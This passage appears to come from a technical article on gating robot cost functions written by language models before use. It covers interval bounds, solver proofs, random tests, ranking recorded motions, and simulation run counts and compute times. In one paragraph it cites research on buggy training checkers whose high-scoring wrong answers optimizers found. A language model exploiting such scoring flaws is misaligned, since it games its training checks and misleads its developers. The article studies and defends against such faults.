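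The true maximum is 95.6. Interval analysis overestimates it because it combines the largest goal term, at $x=0$, with the largest penalty, at $x=1.5$, although $x$ cannot have both values at once. Overestimating the maximum is safe, but it can lead to false rejections. An analyser that treats the square as a product of two independent ranges gets $-0.5$ to 1 for $(x-1)^2$, and would warn that a sound cost could go negative.

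The method works well for division. For the inverse-square term that keeps a robot away from people, the analyser computes the range of the denominator, and the gate rejects the cost function if that range includes zero. If the generated code adds 0.01 to the squared distance, the denominator is always at least 0.01, so the term can't exceed 100 times its weight.

Solver proofs are sharper. An SMT solver, such as the Z3 program that Siboni and colleagues used, takes a logical formula about numbers and either shows that no values satisfy it or returns values that do. To prove a property, the engineer asks for a violation. For the arm, the property might be that no position deeper than 2 cm inside the person's area costs less than the 2 cm position itself. The solver receives the opposite:

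$$\text{find } x\in[0.82,\,1.5]\ \text{ such that }\ J(x)<J(0.82)$$

For version A, the solver proves that no such $x$ exists. For version B, it can return $x=0.90$, where the cost is 0.20, compared with 0.33 at the 2 cm mark.

The solver can also treat the weights as unknowns. With $p$ fixed at 190 and $g$ anywhere from 5 to 30, it can return $g=30$, which lets the arm go 2.7 cm too far. If the engineer limits $g$ to 21, the proof succeeds and covers every later "be faster" request that keeps $g$ within that limit. This is probably the best use of a proof here, because it is done once, before any user makes a request.

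To check a property that compares two situations, the engineer gives the solver two copies of the cost, identical except that the person is farther away in one. The solver then searches for a case where the penalty is higher when the person is farther away. The safe-distance term printed in Hey Robot would fail this check because it penalizes the robot only when it is outside the boundary.

Proofs depend on translating the Python code into the solver's language. Polynomials, comparisons and branches translate well, but array operations and calls to helper functions often do not. Such solvers also handle poorly the sines and exponentials that robot costs frequently contain.

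Property-based tests fill that gap by running the real code on random inputs. The properties can be the same as before: the result is finite, the penalty is never negative, and moving a person away never raises it. What random tests cannot give is certainty. If a fault affects a share $f$ of the possible inputs, the chance that $n$ random tests all miss it is

$$(1-f)^n$$

With 200 tests, a fault that affects 1% of inputs goes undetected about 13% of the time, and a fault that affects 0.1% goes undetected about 82% of the time. Around 3,000 tests would reduce the 82% to 5%. Running them takes little compute, since CoRAL's controller evaluates its cost function more times than that in a single cycle.

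Random sampling can still miss flaws that an optimizer would find, because the optimizer searches for the lowest cost. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes the same problem in checkers, the programs that award points to language models during training. Realistic bugs in those checkers created regions of wrong answers that scored well, and search methods found them. The paper recommends testing the checkers on large numbers of odd inputs before training. The equivalent for a cost function is to add a search for low values to the random tests and then check where the lowest ones occur.

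### The reaching arm at the gate

All five versions of the arm's cost function parse, use only permitted names and have consistent units, but their results on the later checks differ.

| Check | A (sound) | B (weak penalty) | C (bonus) | D (no minimum) | E (person closer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every weight between 0.1 and 10 | refused | passes | refused | refused | refused |
| Penalty never negative | passes | passes | refused | refused | passes |
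| $p$ at least $9g$ | passes | refused | refused | refused | passes |
| Cost rises at 2 cm inside the measured area | passes | refused | refused | refused | refused |

Cicek and colleagues suggested the range in the top row to their model. Using that range as the gate's rule would be worse than having no rule here, because it rejects the sound cost and accepts one that puts the arm 10 cm into the person's area. Weight limits therefore have to be derived from the particular formula being checked.

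A sign test catches C and D. B passes it, and goes on passing until the gate knows that $p$ must be at least nine times $g$. That rule came from solving for the arm's resting position, which is rarely possible for a real cost. The bottom row reaches the same verdict from the slope at the 2 cm mark:

$$J'(0.82)=2g(0.82-1)+2p(0.82-0.8)=0.04p-0.36g$$

The slope is positive exactly when $p>9g$, so the gate needs only the operator's tolerance and the ability to evaluate the cost. The slope is $+4.0$ for A, so the cost pushes the arm back, and $-3.2$ for B, so the cost pulls the arm further in.

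No analysis of the code can separate E from A. The slope test can, but only if the gate takes the person's position from the sensors. The gate then tests at 0.72 m instead of 0.82 m and finds a slope of $-5.6$. *Understanding Misconfigurations in ROS* (2024) studies faulty settings in the Robot Operating System, a common framework for robot software. It reaches the same conclusion from practice, that reliable detection requires knowledge of the robot's hardware, surroundings and intended use, which the code does not contain.

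A real arm has several joints and momentum, and its controller plans over a limited horizon, so the slope at one position does not determine where the arm stops. The test can still catch a bad cost function early, but passing it proves much less than in this example.

### An audit of 174 generated controllers

The fullest published trial of these methods was on controllers for a simulated steel mill, not on cost functions. In hot rolling, a mill squeezes a heated slab to its target thickness over several passes. Before each pass, a controller chooses how much thickness to remove, how long to wait and how fast to roll. Siboni and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write and revise such controllers as short Python programs, then ran an automated audit on 174 of them.

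The audit has five layers. The first runs 29 checks on the syntax tree for problems such as forbidden imports, missing return values and unguarded divisions. The second uses interval analysis to test whether the outputs stay within bounds. The third is a catalogue of 11 properties that a rolling controller should have, such as never making the slab thinner than the target. In the fourth, Z3 tries to prove those properties for all inputs in the permitted ranges. The fifth runs each program on 207 inputs, 200 random and seven awkward cases chosen by hand, and tests whatever Z3 could not decide. The whole sequence took a median of 0.05 seconds per program, and at most 0.24 seconds, on a server processor.

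No program had a serious finding. The table gives the results for some of the properties.

| Property | Proved | Disproved | Left to tests | Programs that failed the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never rolls below target thickness | 174 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Never exceeds the reduction limit | 174 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Never asks for a negative reduction | 174 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Thicker slab gets a larger reduction | 0 | 0 | 174 | 13 |
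| Finer grain gets a longer wait | 98 | 0 | 76 | 0 |
| Higher force gets a lower speed | 45 | 2 | 127 | 0 |
| Speed responds to force or temperature | 0 | 0 | 174 | 92 |

The three perfect rows don't measure how good the programs are. The simulator gives every controller a mask, a list of the reductions that are physically allowed at that moment, and enforces it before each pass. The mask excludes any reduction that would overshoot the target or exceed the limit. Z3 proved that actions within the mask are safe, which is true for any program, good or bad. An engineer could similarly produce a perfect record for generated cost functions by proving that the robot obeys a speed limit the solver already enforces.

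The best-scoring program passed with a few warnings and no errors, but in simulation it got stuck on five of 42 cases outside the conditions used during the search. A simple hand-written controller failed to finish only two. In one of the five, the program had to roll a slab to 2 mm and had reached 5.400015 mm when the mask allowed a reduction of 3.4 mm. Because the remaining distance exceeded that limit by 0.000015 mm, the program skipped its finishing step and requested a 0.5 mm pass. The simulator ignores passes under 1 mm, so the slab didn't change and the program repeated the request until time ran out. None of the 11 properties required the program to make progress. Siboni and colleagues point out that one extra line would have caught the problem by requiring the program to remove at least 1 mm whenever at least 1 mm remains and the mask allows a 1 mm pass.

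The same program also exceeded force or torque limits 13 times across 81 ordinary cases, compared with four times for the hand-written controller. The audit did not detect these violations because it checks properties of the action the program selects, not the force and torque that the action produces in the mill.

This gap would be wider for a cost function, because a proof about the cost is one step further from the robot's motion. A controller outputs an action, which an audit can compare directly with a limit. With a cost function, an optimizer chooses the action only after using a model of the robot to compare thousands of the numbers the function outputs.

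The audit tool also had faults. Its test masks did not match the simulator's, so it wrongly reported that 22 sound programs broke safety rules or output limits. The interval analyser crashed on two programs. More seriously, when the translator met code that it could not convert for Z3, it sometimes kept an old value of a variable and continued. As a result, Z3 gave invalid proofs for 63 programs that a thicker slab gets a larger reduction, and invalid disproofs for 45 others. The best program was among the 63, but its requested reduction is 2.0 mm at a thickness of 7.00 mm and only 0.7 mm at 7.05 mm. The 207 tests did not detect this either. Another property passed for all 174 programs because the tool was comparing a formula with itself. After the repair, Z3 could prove that property for 98 programs.

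Siboni and colleagues found these faults by running the tool on a large number of programs, and corrected them before producing their final results. Someone who builds a gate for cost functions could test it the same way, using deliberately broken ones. Versions B, C and D of the arm's cost function are a reasonable start, because a correct gate would reject all three.

The number of warnings was a poor indicator of quality. Better programs had slightly more warnings because they were longer, so a gate that ranks cost functions by warning count would tend to favor short, crude ones.

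### What researchers check in generated rewards

Nobody appears to have published a unit check, an interval analysis or a solver proof of a generated cost or reward function. The published checks are simpler, and nearly all concern rewards for reinforcement learning. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) describes basic unit tests that check whether the code runs and returns a value of the right type and shape. Any failure goes back to the language model for repair. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* uses a trial on dummy inputs with up to three retries.

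In that paper, reward code that ran without errors evidently still made agents worse on average. On LavaGap, a small grid world where an agent must get past lava, agents trained with only the environment's own reward succeeded 64% of the time. Agents trained with a reward that Claude Haiku 4.5 had written in one attempt, and that had passed the trial, succeeded 38% of the time. Results varied widely between training runs, and the figures do not carry over to an optimizing controller because these agents used learned policies.

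Other researchers use a language model as the reviewer. In *Auto MC-Reward* (2023), which trains agents to play Minecraft, a second model checks each reward function for syntax errors and misunderstandings of the task, and can return it for revision up to three times. Some errors still appeared only when the code ran. Unlike a parser, a reviewing model can detect that the model that wrote the code misread an instruction, but it may well misread the instruction in the same way.

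Another option is to generate several versions of the cost function and compare them. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) screens rewards before simulation by how consistently their components recur across samples. Comparing versions could catch an occasional error such as the reversed sign in Hey Robot, which occurred in one of ten attempts. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of that error, a majority vote among three would be wrong about 2.8% of the time. Independence is doubtful, though, because an unclear instruction can cause the same error in every attempt. Unusual components are also not always mistakes: the paper found that some highly uncertain ones may be useful new ideas, and its method spends extra effort tuning them.

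## Scoring recorded motions whose ranking is already known

The test of direction in the previous section compares two states, one with the person near and one with the person far. A ranking test does the same with whole motions. The engineer keeps a small set of recordings and labels each one good or bad, and the gate computes the total cost of each under the new function. The function passes only if

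$$J(\tau^+)<J(\tau^-)$$

for every good motion $\tau^+$ and bad motion $\tau^-$ of the same task.

For the reaching arm, the stopping position can represent the whole motion. Stopping at 0.78 m, just short of the person's area, is good and has a cost of 0.484 in versions A to D, because the penalty is zero there. Stopping at 0.90 m is bad. Its cost is 2.0 under A, which is higher than 0.484, so A passes. Its cost is only 0.20 under B, so B fails the gate. C and D also fail, because the cost of the intrusion is 0.05 in C and zero in D.

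The engineer only has to judge which motion is better, without working out a derivative or a rule such as "$p$ at least nine times $g$". Reversed signs, badly balanced weights and missing terms can all cause the cost function to rank two motions in the wrong order or score them equally. Scoring is quick, since fifty recordings of 100 steps take only 5,000 evaluations, and most of the work is collecting the recordings.

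### Choosing the recordings

The two motions in a pair should start from the same state in the same scene and last equally long. If no term can be negative, the total cost can only grow with time, so a run that crashed after two seconds can have a lower total than a successful run that took ten. Repeating the crashed robot's final state until the lengths match prevents the crashed run from scoring better just because it was shorter. The gate should also score segments as long as the controller's horizon, because a detour around a person may not lower the total cost until after the horizon ends. Each recording must contain every input the new cost function uses.

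Near misses are usually more informative tests than obvious failures. The table shows the smallest penalty weight $p$ for the arm that passes with different pairs of motions. The operator's 2 cm tolerance requires $p$ to be at least 90.

| Good motion stops at | Bad motion stops at | Passes if $p$ exceeds | A ($p=190$) | B ($p=10$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 m | 1.20 m | 0.5 | passes | passes |
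| 0.78 m | 1.00 m | 12 | passes | refused |
| 0.78 m | 0.90 m | 38 | passes | refused |
| 0.78 m | 0.83 m | 217 | refused | refused |
| 0.82 m | 0.83 m | 70 | passes | refused |

B passes the check when the bad motion ends 40 cm inside the person's area. The pair with 0.90 m rejects B but would pass $p=50$, which stops the arm 3.3 cm inside. The fourth pair wrongly rejects A, which stops the arm only 1 cm inside, because A ranks a stop 3 cm inside above one 2 cm short of the area. In the last row, the good motion is the deepest stop that the operator tolerates, and the threshold comes closest to 90.

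The set should still include obvious failures. Suppose the language model writes A's penalty so that it applies only between 0.80 and 0.95 m, as if the area ended at 0.95 m. The cost still ranks the near misses at 0.83 and 0.90 m as A does, but its minimum is now at the goal, 20 cm inside the area. Only the bad motions at 1.00 and 1.20 m reveal the fault.

Version E has the same code as A, so the gate accepts both when the recordings have the person's area at 0.80 m. A recording with the area at 0.70 m distinguishes sound code from code with a hard-coded position. In that scene, the hard-coded function assigns a cost of 1.02 to stopping at 0.68 m and 0.40 to stopping at 0.80 m, which is 10 cm inside the area, so the gate rejects it.

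Bad recordings are scarce because operators stop a robot before it hits something. An engineer can make them by editing good recordings or adding noise to them. *PROF* (2025), a paper on learning from a fixed set of demonstrations, uses noise to score reward code written by a language model. The score is the share of expert motions that receive a higher reward than other recorded motions and noisy copies of themselves, with a small tolerance because the best motion may not be unique. This is the closest published method to a ranking test for generated costs, though it is meant to rank candidate rewards, not to protect a robot. Noise makes a motion jerky, so a cost could pass a comparison with noisy copies just by penalizing jerk.

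A new instruction can change which motion is better. When the user asks for distance, a drive that passes a person at 3 m should rank above one that passes at 1 m. This pair would have caught the reversed sign in Hey Robot. For "Follow the closest human", the 1 m drive should rank higher. The engineer needs a permanent set of pairs whose order no instruction may reverse, such as stopping short of a person ranking above hitting them, and a separate set for each kind of request. If a request is entirely new, only the permanent set applies until someone labels more motions.

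### What sanity checks found in driving rewards

Formulas written by experts can also rank a single pair of motions wrongly. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) surveys 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and examines ten of them closely. People wrote the reward functions in those publications, but the paper's checks apply equally to cost functions written by language models. One check compares a car that drives halfway to its destination and crashes with a car that stays parked. Nine of the ten reward functions were described in enough detail to calculate both scores, and seven of those nine scored the crash higher.

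Passing that comparison does not show that the penalty is large enough. Knox and colleagues therefore add a successful trip and look for the probability of success $q$ at which the reward function values driving and staying parked equally. In terms of cost,

$$J_{\text{parked}}=q\,J_{\text{success}}+(1-q)\,J_{\text{crash}}$$

Suppose success costs 0, staying parked 10 and crashing 50. The order is right, but $q$ is 0.8, so a trip with a one-in-five chance of crashing has the same expected cost as staying parked. On a 10 km route, that risk means one crash every 45 km, counting four completed trips and one that ends halfway.

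Even the strictest of the nine rewards would allow 2,000 times as many crashes as the paper's rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver. One of the nine came from work on a racing game, which Knox and colleagues say should not be held to real-world standards. A controller that plans with one predicted motion doesn't weigh collision probabilities, but the calculation is useful for any cost that multiplies a penalty by an estimated collision probability.

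Another of the eight checks tests for loopholes. The engineer takes a recording with unwanted behaviour, changes it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and scores both versions. If the original scores better, the reward probably encourages the fault. This is also a good way to produce near misses, because the two motions are otherwise almost the same.

The remaining checks look for missing or duplicated terms, tuning by trial and error, incomplete descriptions of the problem, and rewards that prescribe how to act instead of measuring results. Rewards in 13 of the 19 publications prescribed behaviour, for example by penalizing every lane change, even one that moves the car away from a pedestrian. All eight research groups that described their design process had tuned the reward by watching what it produced, which can fit it too closely to the cases they watched. The same can happen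 when a gate sends failed pairs back to a language model for a revision, so some recordings should stay out of the feedback.

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive framework for validating rewards, but objected that people cannot do some of these checks by hand in a domain as complex as driving. That is a fair criticism of the search for loopholes, but it applies less to a ranking test, which a program can run once it has labelled recordings.

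### Counting how much data a safety cost flags

Recordings can also be used to count how many motions a cost marks as dangerous. In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a function that returns 1 for an unsafe state and 0 for a safe one. A learning program then uses this function to train a policy from recorded data, without trial runs. The function is much simpler than a cost for an optimizing controller, so the results are only indirect evidence about such costs.

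The function must flag all 100 recorded unsafe states and between 10% and 30% of a large set of safe ones. Xue and colleagues require it to flag some safe states because they want a margin around each danger, so that the policy learns to turn away early. If the function fails, the language model receives the percentage flagged and a request to be more or less cautious, for up to ten attempts.

In one task, a simulated robot pushes a box past hazards and pillars, and coming within 0.3 m of a hazard is unsafe. GPT o4-mini's first function used distances of 0.3 m for hazards and 0.45 m for pillars, and flagged 2% of the safe states. After feedback, the model increased the distances to 0.6 m and 0.75 m, and the new function flagged 40% of the safe states. The third and final version used 0.45 m and 0.6 m.

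A second case shows a fault that reading the code would not reveal. A simulated walking robot had to keep its speed below 2.3415. The first function set its limit 5% lower but still missed two of the 100 unsafe states. The speed was recorded only at the end of each time step, so the function could miss a robot that exceeded the limit during a step and then slowed down. A 10% margin still missed one state, so the model raised the margin to 15%.

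Across 17 simulated tasks, policies trained with the checked functions had an average violation score of 0.60, compared with 1.45 when the method used the model's first function unchecked. A score of 1 or less counts as safe, and 15 tasks met that standard with the check, compared with eight without it. The average fell gradually, to 1.35 after at most one round of feedback and 0.90 after at most five. Ten rounds took about 12 minutes in the one task that Xue and colleagues timed, which is acceptable before training but not while a robot waits for a new cost function.

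A cost function that flags all 100 unsafe states may still miss others. One that misses 3% of unsafe states has about a 5% chance of flagging all 100 in a fresh random sample, and repeated feedback on the same 100 states makes a lucky pass more likely. The method also uses the best candidate even if all ten fail. On a physical robot, the check should keep the fallback cost function instead.

An engineer could apply the same count to a penalty term by measuring the share of approved recordings in which the penalty is active. This would find a safety distance that is far too short or too long, but it would miss a bad weight, because versions A and B of the arm's cost penalize the same positions.

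### Comparing a new request with demonstrated ones

The method in *DEMONSTRATE* removes the language model from the writing of the cost. The model only splits a command into sub-tasks, such as "0.05 meters right of object one". An embedding model turns each description into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for similar sentences. A neural network then turns the vector into weights $\theta$ for a cost with fixed features $\phi$:

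$$c(x,u)=\theta^{\top}\phi(x,u)$$

An existing controller performed each of 90 sub-tasks 20 times in simulation. The network learned this mapping from those demonstrations, so its costs are learned rather than written by a language model.

The paper claims that its method can assess hallucinations before the robot moves. The check compares the vector $e_{\text{sub}}$ of a new sub-task with the vectors $e_1,\dots,e_T$ of the demonstrated ones:

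$$\big\lVert\,[\,e_1\;e_2\;\dots\;e_T\,]^{\dagger}\,e_{\text{sub}}\,\big\rVert\le 3.0$$

The symbol $\dagger$ marks the pseudoinverse, which finds the smallest coefficients that combine the demonstrated vectors into the best approximation of the new one. Large coefficients mean the new description can only be built from an awkward combination of the old ones. If a sub-task fails, the language model plans again, and after five failed tries the robot refuses the task.

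The measure can accept a vector that is unrelated to the demonstrations. Suppose the demonstrated vectors are $(1,0,0)$ and $(0.9,\,0.44,\,0)$. A new vector $(0,1,0)$ needs coefficients of about $-2.05$ and $2.27$, whose combined size is 3.06, so the check rejects it. The vector $(0,0,1)$ is perpendicular to both demonstrated vectors, so its best approximation uses coefficients of zero and it passes. Real sentence vectors are rarely separated this cleanly, but a safer check would also limit the approximation error.

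The evidence for the check is thin. The paper gives no rates of false acceptance or false rejection, and it illustrates the check with only three sub-tasks. The check accepts a sub-task that resembles the demonstrations. It rejects one that involves a much larger distance and another that refers back to an earlier step. In a separate trial, the demonstrations covered movements of 4 to 12 cm. The robot opened a drawer by 5.8 cm when asked for 5 cm and by 8.9 cm when asked for 10 cm, and it refused a request for 15 cm.

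Its main experiment allows a partial estimate. In 200 simulated runs of four tasks, every plan the robot carried out had passed the check, but 24 runs failed because the sub-tasks together did not match the user's request, and another four failed because the learned cost was too imprecise. The check measures whether a description is familiar, and a familiar sub-task can still be the wrong one. For generated costs, a similar measure might be more useful for deciding whether the stored recordings are relevant to a new request.

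### Measuring the distance from an approved cost

If a trusted cost already exists, the gate can measure how far the new one departs from it. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, propose a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), designed for learned rewards. The calculation first removes potential shaping, a kind of extra reward of the form $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$. Here $\Phi$ assigns a value to each state, and $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count less. Over an unlimited future, shaping does not change which behaviour is best. The second step computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two rewards over a sample of state changes and converts it into a distance between 0 and 1:

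$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The second step alone is enough to compare the arm's costs. At positions 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 m, the distance between costs A and B is 0.80. At 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 m, the distance is zero because the two costs differ only inside the person's area.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits the harm. If the robot optimizes the new reward $R_B$ instead of the trusted reward $R_A$, its loss, measured by $R_A$, is at most

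$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\;D(R_A,R_B)$$

$K$ depends on how well the sample covers the state changes that the two best policies produce. If either policy produces a state change that is missing from the sample, no finite $K$ exists and the guarantee no longer holds.

EPIC ignores scale and shaping, but both matter to an optimizing controller. Multiplying a cost by ten leaves it at distance zero from the original, although it changes the motion in MPPI. Shaping matters when the controller plans only $N$ steps ahead, because it adds $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$ to the total, and the first term depends on where the plan ends. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) also objects that EPIC's first step evaluates learned rewards outside their training data, where their values are inaccurate.

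A new instruction is also supposed to change the cost. At the five positions from 0.6 to 1.0 m, raising the arm's goal weight $g$ from 10 to 20 gives a distance of 0.11 from A and keeps the intrusion within the 2 cm limit. Raising it to 30 gives a distance of 0.23 and exceeds the limit. The distance alone does not show where between 0.11 and 0.23 the intrusion becomes too large, so it is better suited to choosing which changes need closer inspection than to accepting or rejecting them.

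### Motions that nobody recorded

An optimizer can find a motion unlike any of the recorded ones. If the good recordings show ordinary lifts and the bad ones show dropped boards, CoRAL's cutting-board cost could rank every pair correctly even though its uncapped height term would still drive the arm upwards.

Adding recordings helps only if the engineer anticipates which motions to record. CoRAL's controller compares more than 150,000 motions a minute and moves towards those with the lowest cost. Fifty recordings cover little of that range, and they are likely to miss motions where the engineer expected no trouble. To find the motions that a new cost function favours, the engineer has to run the optimizer on it.

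## Running the new cost in simulation first

In a simulated run, or rollout, the robot's own optimizer minimizes the new cost while a physics simulator moves a virtual copy of the robot. *Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol* (2026), which covers generated programs for industrial robots rather than costs, lists failures that can still occur after code passes a structural check. The arm may be unable to reach a point, it may come close to a singularity (a pose in which it cannot move in some direction), or the gripper may never release the part. With a generated cost, a run can also reveal badly balanced weights and motions that lower the cost without doing the task.

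### Setting up the runs

The gate first copies the robot's joint positions and speeds, and the positions of objects and people, into the simulator. Yu and colleagues did something similar so that their controller could plan for a real arm. A detector found each object in the camera image, and software collected the matching depth points, removed strays and fitted a box around the rest to set the object's position in the simulator. If the box is 2 cm off, every simulated run starts with the object 2 cm from its real position.

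The simulation should use the robot's own optimizer, with the same horizon, number of samples and temperature. A stronger optimizer might find motions that the robot's would miss, and a weaker one might miss a loophole that the robot's would find. Keeping the temperature the same also helps reveal cost weights on an unusual scale.

The optimizer predicts the future with its own model of the world, so the gate needs a second model to represent the real world. In CoRAL, a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) guesses each object's mass and friction, and MPPI plans with those guesses. If the gate's simulation used the same values, every push would go as planned. The gate should leave the guess in the planner and draw the true value from a range, for example 0.3 to 0.8 kg for an object the planner assumes weighs 0.5 kg. Cicek and colleagues also have the language model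 correct these guesses after repeated failures, so the gate's rules should specify beforehand whether a run that succeeds only after a correction counts as a pass.

Starting positions need to vary too, by at least the sensors' measurement error, and people should appear in different places. It helps to run the fallback cost from the same starts, because if both costs fail from one of them, the problem is more likely to be the start or the simulator than the new cost.

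### Judging a run without the cost

A low final cost shows only that the optimizer worked. Judging the cost function requires quantities that the simulator records, such as the robot's distance from the person, contact forces, motor torques and the final position of each object.

Yu and colleagues counted a simulated lift as successful if the object stayed above 0.4 m for one second, and a move as successful if one object ended up less than 0.1 m from another. These criteria are good measures of success, but they are weak checks on safety. An arm that raises the object as high as it can reach would pass the lifting test, and CoRAL's uncapped height term favours that motion. A gate should add an upper limit on height and a few conditions that apply to every task, such as no contact with a person and no dropped objects.

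The end of a motion can also look right when the route was wrong. *MCCoder* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happens with Python programs that language models write for factory machines. Again, these are motion programs, not costs. The system runs each program in a simulation engine before it sends any command to the machine. The engine logs every axis, input and output once per millisecond, and a 3D view warns of possible collisions. If the engine reports an error, the system sends the message to the language model, which tries again, up to about three times.

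The test set had 186 tasks, each with a correct program for comparison. With GPT-4o, 82.80% of the generated programs finished at the right end points, but only 69.35% followed the right path throughout. That is a difference of 25 programs. On the 46 hardest tasks the rates were 89.13% and 67.39%. (For a simpler system that Li and colleagues used as a baseline, also with GPT-4o, the printed path score is higher than the end-point score. The path test is supposed to be the stricter one, so those two numbers may have changed places.)

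A new request to a robot usually comes without a correct program, so the gate can't compare paths in this way. It can still keep the full log and apply its limits at every millisecond. A check of only the final position would miss an arm that swings through the person's area and ends up outside it.

### Why a run must outlast the horizon

Suppose the same reaching arm starts at 0.2 m, moves at up to 0.25 m/s, has a joint limit at 1.5 m and plans one second ahead. If we ignore momentum, it moves at full speed until it reaches the lowest point of the cost. The simulator places the edge of the person's area at 0.80 m in every run.

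| Version | Position after 1 s | After 3 s | After 6 s | Simulated intrusion after 6 s | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (sound) | 0.45 m | 0.81 m | 0.81 m | 1 cm | passes |
| B (weak penalty) | 0.45 m | 0.90 m | 0.90 m | 10 cm | refused |
| C (bonus) | 0.45 m | 0.95 m | 1.20 m | 40 cm | refused |
| D (no minimum) | 0.45 m | 0.95 m | 1.50 m | 70 cm | refused |
| E (person closer) | 0.45 m | 0.81 m | 0.81 m | 1 cm | passes |

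All five runs are identical after one second, the length of the horizon. After three seconds, C and D still look the same, although C will come to rest and D will keep moving until it reaches the joint limit.

A short simulation can also fail to reveal that a robot is stuck. Suppose a mobile robot stands 1 m from its goal with a shelf in between, and its cost adds up the distance to the goal over time. Going around the shelf takes the robot out to 1.4 m during the first second and in to the goal over the next two. If the controller plans with a two-second horizon, the detour has a cost of 2.25 and standing still has a cost of 2.0. The controller gets the same result every cycle, so the robot never moves. With a three-second horizon, the detour has a cost of 2.6 against 3.0 for standing still, so the robot sets off. A robot that hasn't moved in a two-second simulation may only be slow to start,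 but a thirty-second simulation shows that it is stuck.

Costs with stages need even longer runs. For example, a run of CoRAL's cutting-board function that ends during the push doesn't test the lifting terms. A sensible minimum is the time the task normally takes, plus enough to see whether the robot then stays where it should.

### How many runs are enough

If a cost fails in a share $p$ of situations, the chance that $n$ independent runs all succeed is $(1-p)^n$, as with random tests of the code. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance drops to 5%:

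$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Sixty runs without a failure therefore give an upper bound of 5%, and 300 give 1%. With few runs the shortcut overestimates the bound, but the exact bound is still high. Ten successes in ten runs, a common sample size in this field, are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%. If one of 60 runs fails, the bound rises to about 8%.

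A bound of 5% is weak for a machine in daily use. An arm that makes 100 reaches a day could fail five times a day with a cost function that passed all 60 runs. But if a single failure is enough for rejection, adding runs makes it more likely that an acceptable cost function will be rejected. If the operator would accept a failure rate of 0.5%, a cost function with exactly that rate has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 60 runs and a 78% chance in 300. Someone should therefore decide, before the runs start, how many failures of each kind to allow. The limit could allow some late arrivals even if it allows no collisions.

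The bound applies only to the mix of situations that the engineer sampled. Sixty runs that start from the same state and differ only in random noise test just one situation. If a person stands within reach in 5% of the sampled scenes, 300 runs include about 15 such scenes. Even if all 15 succeed, the upper bound on the failure rate in this case, which matters most, is still 18%. It is better to run 300 simulations of this case alone.

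Testing repeated revisions also weakens the bound. A cost that fails 5% of the time has a 4.6% chance of passing 60 runs without a failure. If a language model submits ten versions that each fail this often, the chance that at least one passes is about 38%, even with fresh starting states each time. A version that passes after several others were rejected should be tested on a second, larger set of runs.

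### What the computing time depends on

With a sampling controller, most of the work lies in the planning. For a run of $T$ seconds, the number of predicted steps is

$$T\times f\times K\times N$$

where $f$ is the number of control cycles per second, $K$ the number of sampled motions and $N$ the horizon in steps. With CoRAL's settings of 10, 256 and 32, a 20-second run needs about 1.6 million predicted steps. The test world itself needs only 20,000 steps if it advances a millisecond at a time.

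A controller that keeps pace with the real robot can plan 20 seconds of motion in 20 seconds. On the same computer, 60 such runs in sequence therefore take at most about 20 minutes, and 300 take at most about 100 minutes, plus a little time to simulate the test world. Finishing sooner requires a faster simulator or parallel runs.

Four papers from 2026 report simulator speeds. *BiGym 2.0* timed one humanoid robot with its whole-body controller running. *LocoMuJoCo* timed a humanoid on ordinary processors (CPUs) and with MJX, a version of the MuJoCo simulator for graphics processors (GPUs). *MuJoCoUni* ran many copies of MuJoCo on 16 CPU threads, and *FALCON-S* compared CPUs and a GPU on identical flight dynamics.

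| Source | What it simulated | Hardware | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BiGym 2.0* | one humanoid with controller | one CPU core | 360–550 |
| *BiGym 2.0* | the same with three cameras | one CPU core and a GPU | 210–278 |
| *LocoMuJoCo* | one humanoid | CPU | 1,126 |
| *LocoMuJoCo* | humanoids in parallel | CPU | 8,296 |
| *LocoMuJoCo* | humanoids with very simple collision shapes | GPU | 340,000 |
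| *MuJoCoUni* | Franka arms in parallel | 16 CPU threads | about 410,000 |
| *FALCON-S* | aircraft in parallel | 16 CPU cores | about 10,000 |
| *FALCON-S* | 16,384 aircraft in parallel | GPU | 19.5 million |

Each step in *BiGym 2.0* covers 20 milliseconds of simulated time and contains 20 physics steps. The simulation runs 7 to 11 times faster than real time without cameras, and 4 to 6 times faster with them. A check that runs the new cost in simulation can leave the cameras off if the cost uses positions rather than images.

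At *MuJoCoUni*'s speed for the Franka arm, which CoRAL also uses, simulating the predicted steps would take about four minutes for 60 runs and about 20 minutes for 300. This assumes one physics step per predicted step. If the planner needs ten, the times rise to about 40 minutes and more than three hours. Evaluating the cost function would take additional time.

GPUs are fast only when they simulate thousands of copies at once, which suits this task because sixty runs with 256 samples each make 15,360 simultaneous motions. That is close to the number of copies in the last row of the table. Simulating an arm that touches things will be slower than simulating an aircraft in free air. The generated cost function also has to run on the GPU, in a version that has passed the earlier checks.

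Fast GPU simulation can make a failure hard to reproduce. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUSimBench*, tested seven GPU simulators and found that identical starting conditions can lead to different outcomes, both between parallel copies and between repeated runs. The size of the effect depended on the simulator. A gate should therefore save the full record of a failed run, because the starting state and random seed may not reproduce the failure. It should also count the failure even if the cost passes on a second attempt.

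### When successes and wrong-object failures rise together

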